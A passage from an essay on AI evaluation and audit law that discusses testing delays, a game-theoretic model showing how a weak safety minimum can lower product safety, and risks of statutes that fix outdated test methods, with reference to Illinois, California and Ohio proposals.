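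None of these terms removes the burden of delay. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and suggests that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds. This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but someone has to establish how far a model is from the threshold. If a developer's own quick test underestimates the model's capabilities, the model will also be exempt from the longer test that would have exposed the mistake. A regulator could reduce this risk and keep the savings by fully testing a few randomly chosen models that appear harmless.

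Starting earlier would also reduce the delay. Evaluators could begin with a nearly finished version and spend the last weeks checking what has changed. The Forum says that open-ended tests are most useful on a version representative of what the developer will release, so evaluators might have to repeat some early tests. In some cases a thorough test will still delay a safe model, and its developer will lose money. Developers are right that this is a cost, but it doesn't follow that they should decide when it is worth paying.

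### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a case in which a weak rule makes a product less safe, even though companies are free to do more than it requires. In their model, a developer builds a general AI model and a specialist adapts it, say for use in hospitals. The developer brings the product to some level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and the two share the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each addition to safety costs more than the last. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, and neither can evade it.

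A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let x be the safety that the developer provides and y the final level. The product earns 2 × y, which the companies split equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = y − x²

specialist's profit = y − (y − x)²

Without any rule, each company adds 0.5, because adding more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

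Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can do nothing, knowing that the specialist will reach 0.9, and earn 0.9, which is more than 0.75. The specialist has to do all the work and earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than giving up the business. The requirement therefore lowers safety from 1 to 0.9.

If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the final product, each company adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without rules, since each can count on the other to do its part. Neither would have added as much on its own, because half of the benefit would have gone to the other company.

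Laufer and colleagues found that the backfiring occurs in many versions of the model, including ones where companies also invest in performance. It happens only if the developer would have invested in safety without the rule and the specialist can still make a profit. It also depends on customers noticing safety and paying for it. If they didn't, the companies in the example would add no safety without a rule, so even a weak minimum on the specialist could not make the product less safe.

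The model is relevant to whom an evaluation law should cover, although it includes no evaluators and so doesn't directly apply to audits. If a state required hospitals to pass a light check of their AI products but put no duty on developers, developers might leave more of the safety work to the hospitals. This is a reason to cover both, as Kalkar and colleagues want.

Something similar could happen to voluntary testing. After 2028, a developer that now gives METR four weeks with a model might give it only one, and tell customers that an independent auditor has approved its safety practices. This would reassure customers only if they couldn't tell a compliance audit from a test of the model, and many probably can't. Nobody has shown that legal audits lead AI developers to cut back voluntary testing. The Illinois law will provide some evidence, because developers must state with each new model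 how far outside evaluators were involved. A drop in that involvement at companies that have just passed their first audits would support the concern.

### Rules that name a method

A stronger law could also delay better practices by requiring a test that later becomes outdated. Suppose a law in 2028 prescribes a written biology test costing $1 million, and by 2030 everyone agrees that a $4 million laboratory trial is better. An evaluator that adopts the trial must still run the written test to satisfy the law, so it needs $5 million in total. If its budget is $4 million, it will keep using only the written test, even if no developer asks it to.

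Leaving the method open could also let the developers being audited set the standard through their own common practice. In Illinois, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and developers' frameworks must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers give evaluators only a week with a new model, a week may count as the consensus.

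Some of the state texts offer ways to avoid both problems. California's agency must regularly revise its criteria for IVOs as technology and practice change, according to GovBuddy, although its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Ohio bill would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. That would give evaluators a reason, independent of developers, to replace outdated methods, provided the state had staff who could recognize an obsolete test. In Illinois, the state agency can only recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, starting in 2029, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

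Lawmakers could also write into the statute what evaluators can't obtain on their own, and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise it. A right to 60 days of access to a version of the model without safeguards would still be useful in 2030, whatever tests evaluators were running by then.
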